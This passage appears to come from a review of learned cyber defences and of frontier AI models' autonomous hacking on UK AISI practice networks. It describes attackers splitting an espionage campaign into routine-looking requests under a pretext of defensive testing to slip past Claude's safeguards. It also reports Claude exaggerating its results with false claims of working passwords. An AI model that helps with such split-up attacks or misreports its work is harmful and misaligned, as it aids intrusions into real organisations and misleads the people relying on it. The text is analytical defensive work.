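The training is difficult because one action can target any group of computers, and 20 computers form more than a million groups. Lanier and Vorobeychik therefore use a neural network to estimate the value of acting on each computer separately. For each computer, their program keeps the five most promising options and picks one at random, favouring the better ones. It then combines the picks into a single action. This method finds a better response, but not necessarily the best one. They acknowledge that it can miss an attack that is useful only if it hits two computers together.

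### Results for Volt Typhoon

The method was tested on a simulated network modelled on the targets of Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored group that has been breaking into critical infrastructure in the United States since at least mid-2021, according to American agencies. It began with ten computers and ran for 30 steps. At the start, the attacker controlled 40% of the active computers, plus five others that the defender could never clean. The table gives average payoffs against the trained attacker. The fixed routine scans every seven days and resets everything every 30 days.

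| Defence | Attacker, no zero-day | Defender, no zero-day | Attacker, with zero-day | Defender, with zero-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 1,328 | −15 | 612 | −32 |
| None | 1,274 | −38 | 954 | −108 |
| Fixed routine | 840 | −442 | 780 | −1,500 |

The trained defence gave the defender the best payoff of the three in both experiments. Without a zero-day, however, the attacker did slightly better against it than against no defence, and much better than against the fixed routine. The routine's scans and resets did the defender far more harm than they prevented, so the trained defence did better largely because it left the computers free to work.

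When the attacker had a zero-day, the trained defence reduced the attacker's payoff by more than a third compared with no defence. The researchers set the value of work a hundred times lower in that experiment, so the defender lost less by interrupting it, and the result does not mean that zero-days help defenders. In other tests, the defender scanned less often as work became more valuable, and stopped defending altogether when the penalty for defensive actions was high enough. She also scanned less in larger networks, where one scan covers a smaller share of the computers, even though the attacker controlled a larger share of them.

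Whether a real company should follow this advice depends on how closely the model's payoffs match its own. In the model, the defender loses 1 for each compromised computer in each step, and a finished job is also worth 1. A company with its customer database on one of those computers would probably consider its compromise a larger loss than an unfinished job.

The attacker in CyGym adapts to the defence during training, but the final comparison is only a weak test of this. Against the trained defence, the trained attacker did better than one who acted at random and one who did nothing. Lanier and Vorobeychik take this and the matching result for the defender as confirmation of an approximate equilibrium. A harder test would be to freeze the finished defence and train a new attacker against it. An equilibrium strategy need not do well against other defences, but the trained attacker had learned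 little about them. Against the fixed routine it earned 840, while random attacks earned 1,044.

They also did not run the same game with a fixed chance of detection. The design gives the attacker a reason to be quiet, but the experiments do not measure how much quieter the attacker became.

### Responding to a hidden attack stage

Phan and colleagues built DeepStage to choose a response according to how far an intrusion has progressed. The defender cannot see the stage directly, so DeepStage estimates it. Every five minutes, the system combines computer logs and network alerts into a provenance graph, and a neural network reduces the graph to 128 numbers. A second network uses the series of graphs so far to assign a probability to each of seven possibilities: no attack, reconnaissance, first compromise, gaining higher privileges, moving between machines, remote control, and data theft.

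This is the same kind of belief that Hammar and Stadler's defender used, but it covers more states. The neural network learns it from labelled examples, so the defender does not have to specify how often attackers begin or continue. However, the quality of the examples limits how accurate the estimate can be.

A third program chooses among 29 responses, each with a penalty, from 0.01 for ordinary monitoring to 0.9 for restoring a machine from a saved copy. In training, it scores 1 if the attacker falls back to an earlier stage, 0.5 if the stage doesn't change and 0 if the attacker advances, minus a fraction of the response's penalty. The designers multiply both the points and the deduction by weights that depend on the stage, so stopping a theft counts four times as much as stopping reconnaissance.

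The weight on cost is zero when no attack is under way, so the program receives no penalty in training for cutting off an innocent user at those times. The reward therefore leaves out the false alarms that limited the defender in every single-round game. The listed weights on cost and security rise almost in step, so the balance between security and disruption is about the same at every stage of an attack, although the paper describes the weight on cost as falling in later stages.

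Phan and colleagues tested DeepStage on six virtual machines, with a seventh as the attacker. They compared it with an earlier learned defence that estimates risk from an attack graph, and with a version of DeepStage that had all the stage weights set to 1. They counted a campaign as stopped if the attacker did not reach a critical stage such as remote control or theft.

| Defence | Average F1 score | Campaigns stopped |
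|---|---|---|
| Attack-graph baseline | 0.728 | 68.5% |
| DeepStage, equal weights | 0.797 | 76.7% |
| DeepStage | 0.887 | 84.7% |

The gain of 16.2 percentage points over the attack-graph baseline is hard to interpret, because that defence had only 11 responses to choose from and less detailed information. The eight-point difference from the version with equal weights is a fairer comparison. As described, that version differs only in the weights, so the experiment doesn't show how much the stage estimate contributes.

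The attacker in these tests did not adapt. The researchers randomly varied ten scripted campaigns from Caldera, a MITRE tool that runs attacks automatically. They do not mention keeping any of the ten out of training. An intruder who had studied DeepStage might try to disguise a late step as an early one to get a milder response.

Even when the attacker did not adapt, 15.3% of the campaigns reached a critical stage. Using the earlier calculation for retries, an attacker who could run ten independent campaigns without penalty would have an 81% chance of reaching a critical stage at least once. How realistic that is depends partly on the effort and risk of running another campaign.

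### AI systems on practice networks

AI systems can now carry out long attacks without human help, so each further attempt takes less human effort. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this ability on cyber ranges, which are practice networks that run real software. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

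Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gives an earlier AISI figure for GPT-5.5 of 2 of 10.

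These samples are too small to rule out luck as the reason for the improvement from three successes to six, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The newer version also solved a second range that no model had completed before, which is better evidence of progress.

None of these results measures how well the models avoid detection. AISI states that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that it did not penalize models for actions that would set off alerts. It repeated this statement in July in a comparison that included open-weight models. A model could succeed even if every one of its 32 steps would have set off an alert. If a detector had an independent 5% chance of noticing each step, 19% of otherwise successful attempts would finish undetected.

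AISI has since built a harder range, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, which it describes in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed attempts. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply a true success rate of at least about 74%, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

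Zero Energy's computers had automatic protection, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that it had no security team and no human or AI responders. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and a network configuration error let them reach internal services from the start. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes a deputy technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as saying the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

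Such a team would have had some time to react. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, long enough for about 185 of DeepStage's five-minute snapshots. Nobody has reported how suspicious those snapshots would have looked.

### The price of another attempt

The median run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with its predecessor. The fastest cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. If a defence stopped 95% of attempts, an attacker would need 20 on average to succeed. These would cost about $3,400 at Astra's median price, assuming that a failure costs as much as a success and has no other consequences. The second assumption matters more, because an attacker who fails may lose access or alert the defender, even if computing gets cheaper.

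An attempted attack can also make the next one easier. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by building on a different model's progress on the same system. A defender who stops an intrusion but only partly cleans up may therefore face a cheaper attack next time.

A few experiments have added defenders. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an AI attacker took over both practice networks, one with about 20 machines, when nobody defended them. When AI defenders strengthened the systems, watched for intrusions and responded to them, the attacker's success fell to between 0 and 55% across the scenarios tested. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that AI attackers gave different results from run to run, fell for decoys and left warning signs when defenders put them under pressure.

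Both papers suggest that AI attackers leave evidence that a detector can use. But the papers date from April and June, before AISI published its results for the Astra models, and a stronger model may need fewer noisy attempts. It could also try to avoid detection if its instructions gave it a reason to.

### A campaign split into small requests

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) is the best-known account of an AI-run campaign against real organisations. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion.

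The operators divided the work into small requests that looked like routine technical tasks, and told Claude it was helping a security company with defensive tests. A filter that judged each request separately would have much the same difficulty as a detector that judges each hour's upload separately. But the AI provider can examine all of an account's requests together, and may recognise a campaign that no single request reveals. Anthropic noticed the activity in September 2025 and closed the accounts as it identified them. This one case can't be used to estimate a detection rate, because the number of campaigns Anthropic missed is unknown.

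Outside researchers doubted parts of Anthropic's account, and Ars Technica reported that security specialists were sceptical that the AI had achieved much more than existing automated tools. Anthropic did not publish the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders would need to check the account or look for the same group. The figure of 80% to 90% is the company's own estimate of the AI's share of the work, which is hard to define when some tasks take a second and others require judgement. Anthropic also first reported thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

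The company itself reported that Claude sometimes exaggerated its results, such as by claiming to have passwords that did not work. Checking its claims slowed the operators down. The case is reasonable evidence that attackers split their work to get past safeguards. It is much weaker evidence about how far an AI system can run a campaign alone, and it provides little evidence about how well the targets' own detectors worked.

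### What the simulations leave out

Ordinary activity is the hardest part of a real network to imitate. CyGym draws its jobs from a probability distribution and trains the detector on the same kind of traffic, so its users never start a new project or change their habits. Zero Energy had no real users. A small test network also produces too little harmless activity to measure rare false alarms. If six machines ran for a day without a false alarm, the true average for those machines could still be as high as three a day, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a company with 6,000 machines might get 3,000 false alarms a day.

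The tests also leave out human analysts. DeepStage carries out its responses automatically, but a real analyst may have a long queue, distrust the alarm, or need permission to disconnect a server. She may also do something useful that is not among the 29 responses, such as phoning the employee whose account looks strange. Phan and colleagues plan to add explanations to help analysts check the system's decisions, but they have not yet tested the system with analysts.

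Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, point out that the leading commercial security products now contain AI components that act on their own. A defence program that learned in a simulator to adjust a passive tool may behave differently when the tool also makes decisions.

The simulated attacker is unrealistic in two ways. In CyGym, it is too strong because it can fail thousands of times in training and gradually learn what the defence tolerates, while a real intruder may lose access after one mistake and may never find out which detector caught them. In the Volt Typhoon experiments, however, the attacker is too limited, because it can only attack, look for more computers or wait. The models that solved Zero Energy built their own tools and devised new techniques, and a defence trained against those three actions has not been trained against anything similar.
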